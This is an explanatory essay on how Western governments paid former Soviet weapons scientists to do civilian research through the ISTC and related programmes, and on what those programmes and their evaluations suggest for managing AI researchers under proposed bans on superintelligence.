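# Redirecting displaced weapons scientists as a model for managing AI researchers under a ban

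## Why an AI ban raises the question of what its researchers do next

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Western governments and Japan paid thousands of former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that they would not sell their skills to countries that wanted nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This practice is usually called redirection. The best-known body to attempt it was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which opened in Moscow in 1994. Some people who want governments to halt the development of more capable artificial intelligence now cite the ISTC as a precedent for dealing with AI researchers, whose work a ban would make illegal.

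An AI ban is a national or international legal prohibition on developing more capable general-purpose AI, including some of the research behind it. So far such bans exist only as proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled an American bill on 23 September 2026 (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would outlaw any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written its rules, and expose individual offenders to up to 20 years in prison. A British bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the same month would also curb the precursors of superintelligence and create new criminal offences. Neither bill is likely to become law. Out-Law noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent'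 AI* that bills of the British kind very rarely do, and that the American one conflicts with Trump administration policy.

A much more detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, whose staff regard superintelligence as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a model treaty, called the draft agreement here. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that halts work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist yet.

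### Why some bans cover research as well as chips

AI systems improve mainly because developers use more computer chips, find more or better data, and discover, through research, better methods for turning chips and data into a capable system. Chips are the easiest of these for a government to control, because they are expensive physical objects that only a few factories make.

The draft agreement begins with chips. It sets limits on the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may spend on training a model. Above 10²⁴ operations training is illegal, between 10²² and 10²⁴ it needs approval and monitoring, and below 10²² it is free. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. (An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip; sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

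These limits would not stay effective for long if research continued. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The upper limit is a hundred times the lower one, and at that rate a hundredfold reduction takes a little over four years. A model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would then need 10²², which someone could perform on sixteen H100s in about a week without permission. A government could lower its limits every year, but it would eventually have to inspect home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong and may be impossible.

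Progress can also jump suddenly, which an average doesn't show. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold by itself, or roughly two years' worth of progress. A very different approach to AI might need far fewer chips than the current one. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea, and defend them in this case only because they think limits on chips alone would fail.

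Controlling chips would also stop some of the research, since researchers need chips for their experiments, but it wouldn't stop all of it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reports that around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster of that size. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and finding out which ones will last takes enough chips to attract notice. Even so, a few people could do a good deal of useful work on equipment that inspectors are unlikely to find, so a government that wants to stop that work has to deal with the people who do it.

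The argument assumes that people do the research, but Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. As that share grows, a government achieves less by managing human researchers and has to worry more about who can run the AI systems.

### What the draft agreement asks of researchers

Two articles of the draft agreement deal with research. Article VIII defines restricted research, which is research that an AI ban prohibits or allows only under monitoring. It covers four kinds of work:

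- better training methods for general-purpose AI, where they would greatly raise its abilities or cut the computation it needs;
- ways of spreading training over many sites, or otherwise slipping under the limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

The draft still allows and encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

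An international office, the Research Controls division, would sort restricted research into two classes. Controlled research could continue, but the government concerned would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Prohibited research would have to stop, and no government could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. This rule would cover a professor who lectured on a prohibited method as well as an engineer who used it. The division could also move the boundaries as circumstances changed, so a project that was lawful when it began might be prohibited a year later. When a ban began, no government could therefore draw up a final list of the people it would affect.

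*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a second version of the text. Its writers say they are not policymakers and offer it as an illustration. Its restrictions go further than the report's. *Article VIII* adds a fifth category for research into any approach to AI other than machine learning, the family of methods in which a computer learns from data. It also uses "banned" where the report uses "prohibited".

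Under Article IX, which covers enforcement, each government would have a domestic agency keep in touch with researchers who work near the boundary of restricted research, so that they know where it lies. The agency would also punish those who cross it and run a secure channel for reporting restricted discoveries made by accident. The draft doesn't specify penalties, but Scher and colleagues say they may need to be severe. In a footnote, they suggest that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

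Article IX also proposes ways for governments to check on one another. American and Chinese auditors would work inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. Officials from the two countries would interview people who had once done restricted research or who now work close to it, and the Research Controls division would monitor the "employment status" of the same people. The website's version of *Article IX* has "employment status and whereabouts", but the November 2025 report omits "and whereabouts". The difference matters to the researchers because a tax office already knows who employs most of them, whereas a government must follow them or make them report to know where they are.

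In their commentary on this article, Scher and colleagues cite the ISTC as a precedent for monitoring where researchers work. They also cite it as proof that incentives can complement penalties in keeping experts away from restricted research, and they acknowledge that the agreement may leave some of those experts unemployed. The second use is better supported. According to the National Research Council's *Introduction and Background* (1996), the ISTC's founding agreement aimed to give weapons scientists opportunities to turn their talents to civilian work. Its stated objectives did not include monitoring the careers of people the centre did not fund.

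The draft treaty provides for penalties and monitoring but offers displaced researchers very little incentive. Neither Article VIII nor Article IX obliges a government to pay them or find them jobs. Redirection appears only in the notes on precedent. These cite Project Overcast, through which the United States hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, as a case of controlling researchers by paying them well.

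### The fear that Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills

The central government had funded almost all Soviet science, and weapons work had drawn many of the country's best engineers. That funding shrank from the mid-1980s and then collapsed. The National Research Council found that by 1996 many institutes received between a quarter and a half of their 1980 budgets, salaries often went unpaid for months, and a mid-level researcher's pay was usually estimated at $100 a month.

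Western governments recognized early that weapons scientists who needed money might work for hostile states or terrorists. On 14 February 1992 the US secretary of state, James Baker, visited a nuclear weapons laboratory in the Urals that no American had entered before. The best-paid scientists there earned about 1,500 rubles a month, less than $15 at the tourist rate, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Former Soviet Nuclear Lab Seeks U.S. Aid*. Baker told about a hundred of the laboratory's scientists that outlaw regimes and terrorists might exploit their situation, and promised help to "avoid that terrible choice". American officials were thinking of Libya and Iran.

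Officials in Washington worried about a small group within the huge Soviet nuclear weapons industry. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup* (Kosminsky, 1992), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, quoted the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) as saying that nearly a million people worked in nuclear weapons production and that one or two thousand could design a weapon. The Soviet secret police had once controlled where such people went, but those controls had slackened. The press carried many stories about recruiters from Iran and Libya, and the CIA had begun to list the most important scientists.

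The laboratory's managers disagreed. Its deputy director, Vladislav Nikitin, told reporters that nobody had left and that he knew of no job offers from abroad. He complained that talk of a brain drain was starting to give people the idea of leaving. The scientific director, Yevgeny Avrorin, wanted Western money for projects such as making industrial diamonds with controlled explosions. He said that paying specialists to do nothing was unacceptable, because they need interesting work as well as an income.

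Evidence for the fear remained thin. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported two years later that some lower-level scientists had gone abroad, mostly to China, which already had nuclear weapons, but that those who could design a bomb from memory had stayed. *Emigration of Scientists and Engineers* (National Research Council, 1996) found that official figures on emigration were very limited. Institute directors told the council's committee that many of their best people had left for commercial jobs inside Russia. Western governments acted because the scientists had a motive and an opportunity to leave, though there were few known cases. They could hardly wait for more, since a single experienced designer might save a would-be nuclear state years of work.

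The scientists worried officials in a different way from the plutonium because they carried their knowledge in memory. A guard can lock plutonium in a vault, weigh it and notice when some is missing, but a scientist can cross a border with nothing in the luggage, pass on what he or she knows and still know it afterwards. *Global S&E Labor Force and the United States*, from the US National Science Foundation, notes more generally that cutting-edge research creates unusual skills, which people take with them when they move. Some of this is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down, so a government that steals the documents may still need someone who has done the work. That makes the individual expert valuable to a foreign buyer and gives the expert's own government a reason to offer a better alternative.

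### How the AI case differs, and what a government would have to decide

AI chips are in some ways like plutonium, and AI researchers like the weapons designers, but their circumstances are very different. Soviet weapons scientists worked for the state, whereas private companies do most AI development, as Scher (2025) observed in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*. The Soviet scientists were poor, so a modest foreign grant could change their lives. Leading AI companies pay their researchers very well, and matching those salaries would cost a government far more per person. The weapons laboratories were secret, in closed cities left off official maps, and Baker's hosts could not travel abroad until 1987. AI researchers change employers and countries freely, and they have published much of their work. The paper on Meta's Llama 3 model alone names 559 authors.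 A government would easily find many of these researchers, but it could not withdraw the knowledge they have already made public.

A government that wanted to borrow the ISTC's approach would need to know how the post-Soviet programmes worked and whether they did any good. It would then have to decide whether AI researchers need managing at all, given that a ban already carries penalties, and how many of them should be covered researchers (the people a programme registers, supports or restricts). Tracking them would require a register (an official list of named people with a given expertise) and a way to check that those on it complied. The government would also have to decide whether to find or fund other work for them, and whether to add movement controls (legal limits on where people may travel, live or work, or on which foreign employers they may work for). It would need to define graduation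 (the point at which a person, institute or country no longer needs support) in advance, or accept that the programme might last as long as the ban.

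## How the post-Soviet science centres worked

The ISTC gave research grants to former weapons scientists, who stayed at their institutes and proposed civilian projects. Foreign governments chose which projects to fund. Most of the centre's strengths and limits follow from that arrangement.

### The 1992 agreement and the slow start

The United States, Japan, Russia and the European Communities (which counted as one party) signed the centre's founding agreement in Moscow on 27 November 1992. The text appears in the National Research Council's *Agreement Establishing an International Science and Technology Center* (1996). The centre was meant to give weapons scientists "opportunities to redirect their talents to peaceful activities". It would also help to solve technical problems, support research in fields such as environmental protection and nuclear safety, ease the move to a market economy,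 and bring the scientists into the international scientific community. According to the preamble, support for peaceful work would "minimize incentives" to do things that spread weapons. The agreement does not oblige scientists to take part or forbid them to leave the country.

The centre opened fifteen months later. *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman, 1998) attributes the delay partly to translation. Officials paused in mid-1992 to translate the agreement into all the official European languages, and by the autumn President Boris Yeltsin was in open conflict with the Russian parliament, which refused to consider it. The founders sent staff to Moscow anyway, and the first director, Glenn Schweitzer of the US National Academy of Sciences, prepared procedures and projects in the meantime. When the conflict ended in late 1993, Yeltsin's government went ahead without parliament,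 and the agreement came into force provisionally on 2 March 1994, according to *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*, a profile by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. The governing board met that month and approved projects for thousands of scientists.

By then, two years had passed since Baker's promise in the Urals. An AI ban would make researchers' work illegal on a known date, so a government that wanted to offer them other work would need to have its programme running before that date.

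Each founding party had one vote on the governing board, which decided by consensus, so any funder could block a project. Russia supplied the building, the utilities and the security. The senior managers came mostly from the funding countries, but almost all the staff who oversaw projects were local, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. Alessi and Lehman think that this partnership protected the ISTC from the anti-Western feeling that held up other American programmes in Russia. Lehman later chaired the ISTC's board, so their view is not neutral, but the centre kept working through years when relations were poor.

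### From proposal to project agreement

Anyone, including a foreign company or government, could propose a project under the rules in the National Research Council's *Statute of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996). In practice, most proposals came from scientists, through their institutes. In the typical case that Alessi and Lehman describe, a institution such as the nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, a closed city formerly called Arzamas-16, would lead a team from several institutes. The proposal named the participants and their specialities, and set out the work, the timetable, the costs and any product that might result.

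Before the board could consider a project, the host government had to consent in writing and agree to give auditors access. The government also certified that the people listed as senior weapons scientists had that expertise, which American officials could not verify themselves. GAO found that four biological weapons institutes under Russia's defence ministry had never submitted a proposal, so the State Department had no access to their senior scientists. An AI agreement that relied on each government to present its own researchers would have the same weakness, because a government could hold back the ones it valued most.

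Members of a scientific advisory committee then had thirty days to review the proposal, and each could consult up to three outside experts. The funding governments also ran their own reviews. The United States reviewed every proposal to both science centres, about 1,000 a year. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments checked for conflicts with American policy, such as an institute's work with Iranian scientists in sensitive fields. Advisers from the US national laboratories asked two or three specialists to judge the science and say what they knew about the applicants.

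The American reviewers also recommended rejecting a project if former senior weapons scientists made up less than half of its team, though the United States sometimes shared the cost of such a project with another donor. The rule directed money to the people with the most dangerous knowledge, since junior scientists and technicians posed less of a risk. Alessi and Lehman explain that civilian scientists were still welcome on the teams because weapons specialists often needed help in fields that were new to them.

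Another group of officials asked whether the project could help someone build weapons. They turned down a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. Biology proposals were harder to judge, because it is often difficult to tell offensive research from defensive. The officials also had to consider whether a grant would sustain a weapons institute that might otherwise have cut back its research. Reviewers under an AI ban would face similar problems, since a permitted project on medical diagnosis could easily produce a better training method for general-purpose systems.

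There wasn't enough money to fund every good proposal. Before the ISTC board's meeting in March 2001, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals, found that 92 met its criteria, and funded 31. It preferred projects with many senior weapons scientists and strong science, but it might also fund weaker science at an institute that particularly worried it. By October 1999, the ISTC's donors together had funded 835 of the 1,920 proposals it had registered (Parrish and Robinson 2000, *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain*).

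Once the board had approved a project, the centre's staff and the team negotiated a binding agreement that set a schedule, required regular reports, and barred the transfer of sensitive weapons information. The State Department sometimes insisted on an American collaborator, or on more trips to the West. The institute normally kept the rights to any invention, while the funder could use it commercially in its own territory. The inventors received at least 15% of the institute's royalties. By 1998 the average project had a budget of about $320,000 and lasted thirty months.

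### How the scientists got their pay

Participants filled in timesheets, and every quarter their institute sent the centre a financial report. After checking it, the centre paid each scientist directly into a personal bank account. The founding agreement exempted this income from Russian tax, and the statute limited the institute's overheads to 10% of direct costs, excluding equipment and travel.

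Officials at the centres told GAO that senior weapons scientists earned an average of $20 to $22 a day in 2001, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. The centres counted 220 days as a full year's work, which would bring in $4,400 to $4,840 at that rate. But of the 6,544 senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000, only 207 worked 200 days or more, while 3,156 worked fifty days or fewer and so would have earned at most about $1,100. The ISTC reported a similar pattern for 2004, when it paid 27,104 people for the equivalent of about 9,000 full-time jobs.

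*Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (Woolf, 2008) reports that the State Department intended the grants to supplement the scientists' other income. Most recipients kept their main jobs, and the project agreements did not prevent them from spending the rest of their time on weapons research for Russia.

That was tolerable because the centres existed to keep weapons knowledge away from other countries. A physicist who spent a quarter of the year on fuel cells and the rest on Russian warheads was not working for Iran. An AI ban would aim to stop restricted research at home as well as abroad, so a part-time grant that left a researcher free to continue the old work would defeat the ban's purpose. A government that copied the ISTC would have to pay for most of a researcher's working time, or rely on penalties to prevent restricted work during the rest.

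### What the auditors could see

The founding agreement gave the centre, and any government that paid for a project, the right to examine the project's site, materials, services and accounts. At least once during each project, the centre's specialists and accountants spent a day at the institute. They interviewed scientists in confidence, compared timesheets with the financial reports, and looked at results such as prototypes and experimental data. The State Department also used the Defense Contract Audit Agency, which normally audits American military suppliers. The agency carried out 84 audits in 1999 and 2000, and technical experts joined 44 of them to judge whether the results matched the hours claimed.

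Much of the contact was informal. Scientists dealt with the centre about once a week to buy equipment, book travel or hand in a report. Every American-funded project had a Western collaborator who worked with the team and could tell the centre how the research was going.

The institutes had 20 to 35 days' notice of an inspection, and they could close off any part of the site unrelated to the project. Auditors could not find out what a scientist did on other days, or after the project ended. If a team broke its agreement, the centre could stop the project and demand its money and equipment back. These powers were suited to a funder checking that it got what it paid for, so they are a weak precedent for the career monitoring in the draft agreement.

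### The scale of the ISTC

From 1994 to 2012 the ISTC supported 2,764 projects worth $868 million and paid grants to 75,180 scientists, according to its *Annual Report 2012*. About $541 million of this went to the scientists as pay. Russia had 2,034 of the projects and 60,979 of the scientists. The centre was winding down its work there and allocated nothing to Russian projects in 2012, so these figures are probably close to the final totals for its time in Moscow.

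The publisher's summary of Schweitzer's *Containing Russia's Nuclear Firebirds*, a history of the centre by its first director, gives much higher totals of more than $1.3 billion and nearly 100,000 scientists for 2,740 projects. Its count of scientists includes international partners, which may explain part of the difference. The annual report is the better source because it breaks its totals down by country and funder.

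Environmental research had the most projects, followed by physics, biotechnology and nuclear reactors. In projects that ended in 2012, weapons scientists at Sarov dated groundwater, designed small fuel cells and built an instrument for eye surgery, while a team at Vector, a virology centre near Novosibirsk, looked for drugs against smallpox.

The European Union gave the ISTC $243 million, the United States $225 million and Japan $64 million. Another $277 million came from "partners", organisations that paid for particular projects that interested them. Government bodies supplied $253 million of these partner funds, although the centres had started their partner programmes in the late 1990s partly to depend less on public money. Companies and other private partners supplied the other $24 million, less than 3% of everything the ISTC allocated to projects.

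### Three sister programmes

The Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU) had almost the same rules as the ISTC, but with an added provision for work on the consequences of reactor accidents, which suited Ukraine after the Chernobyl disaster. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United States signed its founding agreement in Kiev on 25 October 1993, and the text is in the National Research Council's *Agreement To Establish a Science and Technology Center in Ukraine* (1996). The STCU began funding projects in 1995 and also served Georgia and Uzbekistan. By March 2001 donors had put $45 million into its projects, compared with $283 million for the ISTC's. It also relied far more on the United States, which provided about 72% of its project money.

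Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP), which the US Department of Energy began in 1994, tried to turn the scientists' skills into products for companies to sell. American weapons laboratories and companies worked with institutes in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus on research that seemed to have commercial promise. Each project was meant to go through three stages, by the end of which it would have an American commercial partner and the government would stop paying. Parrish and Robinson found that few projects had got that far by early 2000. Woolf reports that the programme employed 13,000 scientists, engineers and technicians between 1994 and 2002, many of them temporarily, and attracted about $125 million in matching funds from the private sector.

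The IPP shared costs with industry, which the centres rarely managed, but it lacked their tax exemption, and Russian taxes and high overheads reduced what its scientists received. It also funded some projects through the ISTC. The National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center* lists 13 Russian life-science projects, worth $8.8 million, that the IPP funded this way.

The Nuclear Cities Initiative, which the Department of Energy started in 1998, tried to create civilian jobs in the cities where weapons scientists lived, rather than pay the scientists themselves. It aimed to create 30,000 to 50,000 jobs in the ten closed cities of Russia's nuclear weapons complex within five to seven years, at a cost of $550 million. It would help local people start businesses and make the cities attractive to foreign investors, so that Russia could shrink the complex without leaving its workers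 idle. This was a much broader task than finding projects for a few thousand experts, and Congress doubted that it was feasible. For 2000 the department asked for $30 million, but Congress gave it $7.5 million and told it to work in only three of the cities and two assembly plants. The programme closed in 2003, after the United States and Russia failed to agree on who would be liable if something went wrong.

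### What the centres had no power to do

Participation in the science centres was voluntary. The centres had no dealings with scientists who never applied, and a scientist who held a grant could give it up and take a job abroad without breaking the centres' rules. Alessi and Lehman thought the ISTC was a success and called it a safety valve, but they accepted that it could not prevent every such departure because "some people have their price".

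The centres had no complete register either. They knew who had worked on their projects, and both used codes, described in a later GAO report, to classify participants' weapons expertise. But nobody had a reliable count of the people they were trying to reach. Officials at the centres estimated that there were between 30,000 and 75,000 senior weapons scientists when the Soviet Union collapsed, and an unknown number had since retired, died or found other work. The United States had funded work for about 9,700 senior scientists by the end of 2000, which GAO estimated in its 2001 report to be between 12% and 32% of the total. The State Department believed, from anecdotal evidence, that all the donors together had reached about half. It stayed in touch with some former participants but told GAO that tracking scientists when they were not working for the centres would be impractical.

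Only scientists' own governments could stop them at the border. Russia restricted travel by some defence workers, with mixed results. According to Parrish and Robinson, Russia's security service admitted in July 1998 that two air-defence missile firms had sent employees to work in Iran on false papers.

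## What evaluations of the post-Soviet programmes found

The post-Soviet programmes were meant to prevent the sale of weapons knowledge abroad. Their success is hard to observe, because a scientist who took a grant and stayed in Russia might have stayed without it. Most evaluators therefore counted what they could see, such as grants, working days and jobs. Between 1996 and 2007, a scientific committee assessed the ISTC, congressional auditors examined the science centres and the IPP, and two researchers surveyed Russian scientists. Only the survey compared people who had received Western money with people who had not.

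### The 1996 assessment of the ISTC

The first of these evaluations, the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), came when the ISTC was two years old. Its committee visited 13 participating institutes and met about 100 scientists. By then ISTC grants had paid part of the salaries of some 12,500 people, most of whom had skills related to missiles or weapons of mass destruction. The committee concluded that the centre had met its main objective of offering such people civilian work, and that the research was good. It saw only limited success in helping Russia towards a market economy. The typical weapons scientist had no idea how a business chooses a problem to work on, and Russian industry had little money to buy the results.

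The committee heard mostly from people who had ISTC grants or hoped for more, and it had no comparison group. The objective was also easy to meet, because every grant the centre paid offered civilian work, whether or not the recipient had ever thought of leaving. The committee plausibly inferred that the scientists it met had become less likely to emigrate, except perhaps to Europe or the United States, because they now earned enough to live on, but nobody had measured this.

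Directors and researchers indicated to the visitors that a grant paid, on average, for half of a scientist's time. Later records suggest that this was too optimistic, since GAO found short working times on American-funded projects. The two findings cover different years and groups, so they may both be right, but payment records are better evidence than what the visitors heard.

The National Research Council committee warned that weapons knowledge could spread without much emigration, because "one or two 'Klaus Fuchs's' could cause damage". Fuchs was a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb in the United States during the Second World War and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union without moving there. Hostile governments could also learn from scientists on foreign trips or over the internet. The committee accepted that the ISTC could not stop determined espionage by itself, but thought it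 could realistically reduce scientists' incentive to sell what they knew.

This warning applies to every participation figure the programmes published. These figures measure effort but are a poor guide to how much danger remains. A programme that reaches 95 of every 100 experts and removes all temptation from them may still fail because of the other five. A much smaller programme could succeed if it happened to reach the two or three people who would otherwise have sold what they knew.

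### The 2001 audit of the science centres

A Senate committee asked GAO in 2000 to examine how the State Department chose and supervised the projects it funded. The auditors visited both science centres and nine institutes in Russia and Ukraine, where they interviewed scientists from 35 projects that had received $7.4 million from the United States. They found the centres followed their own monitoring procedures and dealt with the faults earlier audits had found. So there was good reason to believe the scientists were doing the civilian research they were paid for.

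It was much less clear whether the money reached enough of the right people. The centres had estimated that there were 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists, so the roughly 6,500 on American-funded projects in 2000 were between 9% and 22% of the total. GAO could not narrow the range because the State Department lacked complete information on the scientists' number and locations.

The figure of 6,500 is also a rough measure, because it counts someone who worked on a project for a few days the same as a colleague who worked full time. But it leaves out everyone supported only by Europe or Japan, so the centres' combined reach was greater.

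GAO's task was to examine selection and supervision, and it did not try to find out whether fewer scientists had sold their knowledge. Its report is still useful to a government planning a programme under an AI ban, because it shows that officials who don't estimate the size of the target group before they start paying people cannot later say what share of it they reached.

### The 2007 audit of the IPP

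The Energy Department made larger claims for the IPP. By April 2007 it reported that the programme had supplemented the pay of more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians and created 2,790 long-term jobs in private business. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined both figures and concluded that they overstated what the programme had achieved.

The evaluators selected 207 of the programme's 929 projects and obtained usable payment records for 97, which had paid 6,453 people. To be paid, each participant had to declare any experience with weapons of mass destruction. More than half, 3,472, claimed none, and they received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out. The department's own guidance required at least 60% of every team to have relevant experience from before 1991, but 58 of the 97 projects did not meet this requirement. On one project to develop a high-power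 accelerator, 66 of the 75 people paid had claimed no weapons experience.

Teams also changed after the department approved them. A project to find useful biological compounds in Russia began with a list of 27 people and eventually paid 152. The auditors found no sign in the project files that anyone had reviewed the newcomers.

The programme also included 972 participants born in 1970 or later, some of whom may already be counted among those without weapons experience. They were 21 at most when the Soviet Union broke up, so they are unlikely to have worked on its weapons. American laboratory officials disagreed about whether such people belonged in the programme. One at the Argonne laboratory thought it reasonable to question the inclusion of anyone born after the mid-1960s. Officials at Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, wanted to include scientists of any age, because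 older colleagues can pass weapons expertise on to younger ones. Their point about tacit knowledge is fair, but following it would let a programme keep recruiting indefinitely.

The job figures were weaker still. The department relied on what American companies and foreign institutes reported in good faith, and it did not check. The auditors reviewed 48 of the 50 projects that it counted as commercial successes, and came across cases like these:

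- One institute had supposedly gained 350 jobs, but its officials knew of no more than 160 people in such work, most of them part-time.
- A large American company had arrived at its number by dividing what it spent at Russian and Ukrainian institutes by the average salary of an engineer in its Moscow office.
- A project on thorium fuel for reactors accounted for 510 jobs. A separate contract from the Energy Department had paid for more than 400 of them, and by 2007 no more than 12 people still did related work.

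Of the 2,790 jobs, 898 were part-time, and the people in them could keep their posts at a weapons institute. Even if every job had been real and permanent, there would have been only one for every six people the programme had paid.

#### The Energy Department's reply

The department disputed many of these findings. It said that its financial information on all IPP projects showed that most participants had weapons experience and that these participants had received most of the money. It defended including younger scientists, saying that projects sometimes needed them to succeed and that successful projects attracted the older weapons experts. It argued that part-time work counted because it tied a former weapons scientist to a civilian activity. The department also said that it had since confirmed the original number of jobs at the institute with the missing jobs, and that the auditors had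 turned down an offer of further documents.

GAO answered that the 6,453 people in its sample made up more than 38% of everyone the programme claimed to have reached. It doubted that the department could have analysed the records of all the others in the few weeks allowed for comment. GAO had declined the documents because the institute's officials said the figure of 350 had not come from them. The department had not shared whatever evidence it had obtained since.

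The department was right that the 54% without weapons experience cannot be applied to the whole programme, as GAO itself acknowledged, because GAO had chosen its projects by judgement, partly for their size, location and claimed success. The sample also leaves out many early projects, because the department did not collect lists of participants before 2000. It is therefore weak evidence about the 1990s, when the scientists were poorest. People who claimed no weapons experience may also have had some, since Russian secrecy made such declarations difficult to check.

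However, the department could not support its specific claim about jobs. The money also went to many people who had no obvious reason to be in the IPP. This is a serious finding about waste, but it does not show whether the IPP kept any dangerous knowledge out of the wrong hands, because neither the auditors nor the department examined what the real weapons scientists would have done without the programme.

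### The survey of Russian scientists

Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, tried to find out whether the programmes worked. In a PONARS Eurasia policy memo, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, they wrote that they had seen no evidence that the programmes were effective. The State Department paid for their survey to evaluate the ISTC. According to Gerber and Ball (2008), *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a Russian polling firm interviewed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes between November 2002 and January 2003.

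The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* summarises a December 2004 lecture in which Ball presented the main results. About 21% of the scientists would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work. The figure was 12% among those who had received a Western grant and 25% among those who had applied without success or never applied. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

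These numbers do not quite add up. According to the lecture summary, half of the respondents had received Western grants. If 12% of one half and 25% of the other were willing to go, the total would be 18.5%. The sampling method explains part of the gap. The researchers deliberately oversampled ISTC grant-holders, then corrected for this in their later article by giving those answers less weight. In that weighted sample, 41% had received a foreign grant, which would put the total at about 20%. Rounding could account for most of the remaining percentage point. But the two accounts of the survey still give different shares of grant recipients, so it is safest to say that about a fifth of the scientists were willing to go.

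#### Who answered, and who could not

The nuclear ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey missed the people who designed Russia's nuclear weapons. All 20 institutes surveyed were "open" ones, which did civilian as well as military research. The researchers later got into eleven closed biological institutes and interviewed another 600 scientists, but had to let the institutes' own employees ask the questions. Gerber and Ball left these interviews out of their article because respondents probably knew their interviewers.

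Even at the open institutes, the survey covered only scientists who had stayed. The interviewers had to replace 130 scientists on their original lists who were working abroad or somewhere far away, and another 83 who had left the institute. Anyone who had already moved to Tehran would have been in one of these groups.

Within the sample, scientists who had done weapons-related research were as willing to go as their colleagues, and older scientists were less willing than younger ones. This complicates GAO's criticism of the IPP for paying people born after 1970, who had less expertise to sell but may have been more willing to leave.

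#### Did the grants cause the difference?

Scientists competed for Western grants, so the winners probably differed from the rest before they received any money. A physicist with a strong record and friends at Western universities is more likely to win a grant, and also has better job options than working for North Korea. Such differences could produce the gap between 12% and 25% even if the grants changed nobody's mind.

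Some of the survey's other results count against that explanation. Russian foundations also awarded grants by competition, but Gerber and Ball report that these grants made no difference to scientists' willingness to spread weapons knowledge. If talent alone explained the gap, the winners of Russian grants should have been less willing too. Scientists who had never applied for a foreign grant also felt a stronger duty to serve Russia's interests than those who had applied. That should make them less likely to work for a hostile state, which would shrink the gap between the two groups. These results make it more likely that Western grants had some effect of their own, perhaps through the foreign contacts that came with them as much as through the money.

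Applicants whom the ISTC had turned down would make the best comparison, because they too wanted a grant and wrote a proposal. The researchers interviewed some, but the 25% figure in the lecture summary covers everyone without a Western grant, not just them. The answers may also be biased. Interviewers told respondents that the study would evaluate Western support for Russian science, and grant-holders who hoped for another grant had a reason to give answers that would please funders.

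#### Saying and doing

Respondents said only that they would consider working in a certain country, not that they would move there or build weapons. If 21% of the 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists had been willing to go, there would have been about 6,000 to 16,000 candidates. The number known to have gone is at least hundreds of times smaller. This comparison is only a rough illustration, because the survey covered a different group of people a decade later. The survey is useful for comparing groups of scientists, but it cannot predict how many of them would leave.

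### The transfers that came to light

Most scientists who left their laboratories went into other work in Russia or moved to rich countries. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, reported that few Russian weapons scientists had sold secrets, while tens of thousands had left to work as traders and handymen. He had run the ISTC and had no motive to play down the danger.

The Kharkov Institute of Physics and Technology in Ukraine had about 6,500 employees before 1991 and 2,500 in 2007. Its officials told GAO that many young specialists had left in the late 1990s for countries such as Germany, Israel, Canada and Brazil. They said they knew of nobody who had moved to a country that worried the United States or given information to one. They may have been unaware of such cases or unwilling to disclose them, but GAO heard similar accounts elsewhere.

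The best-known exception concerns Iran. In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported strong indications that a foreign expert had helped Iran develop a system for setting off high explosives, of a kind that could be used in a nuclear weapon. A member state had told the agency that the expert had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. He was in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002, officially to help make tiny diamonds with explosives, and also lectured on the physics of explosions. The agency did not name him, but press reports identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist, who denied being a nuclear physicist.

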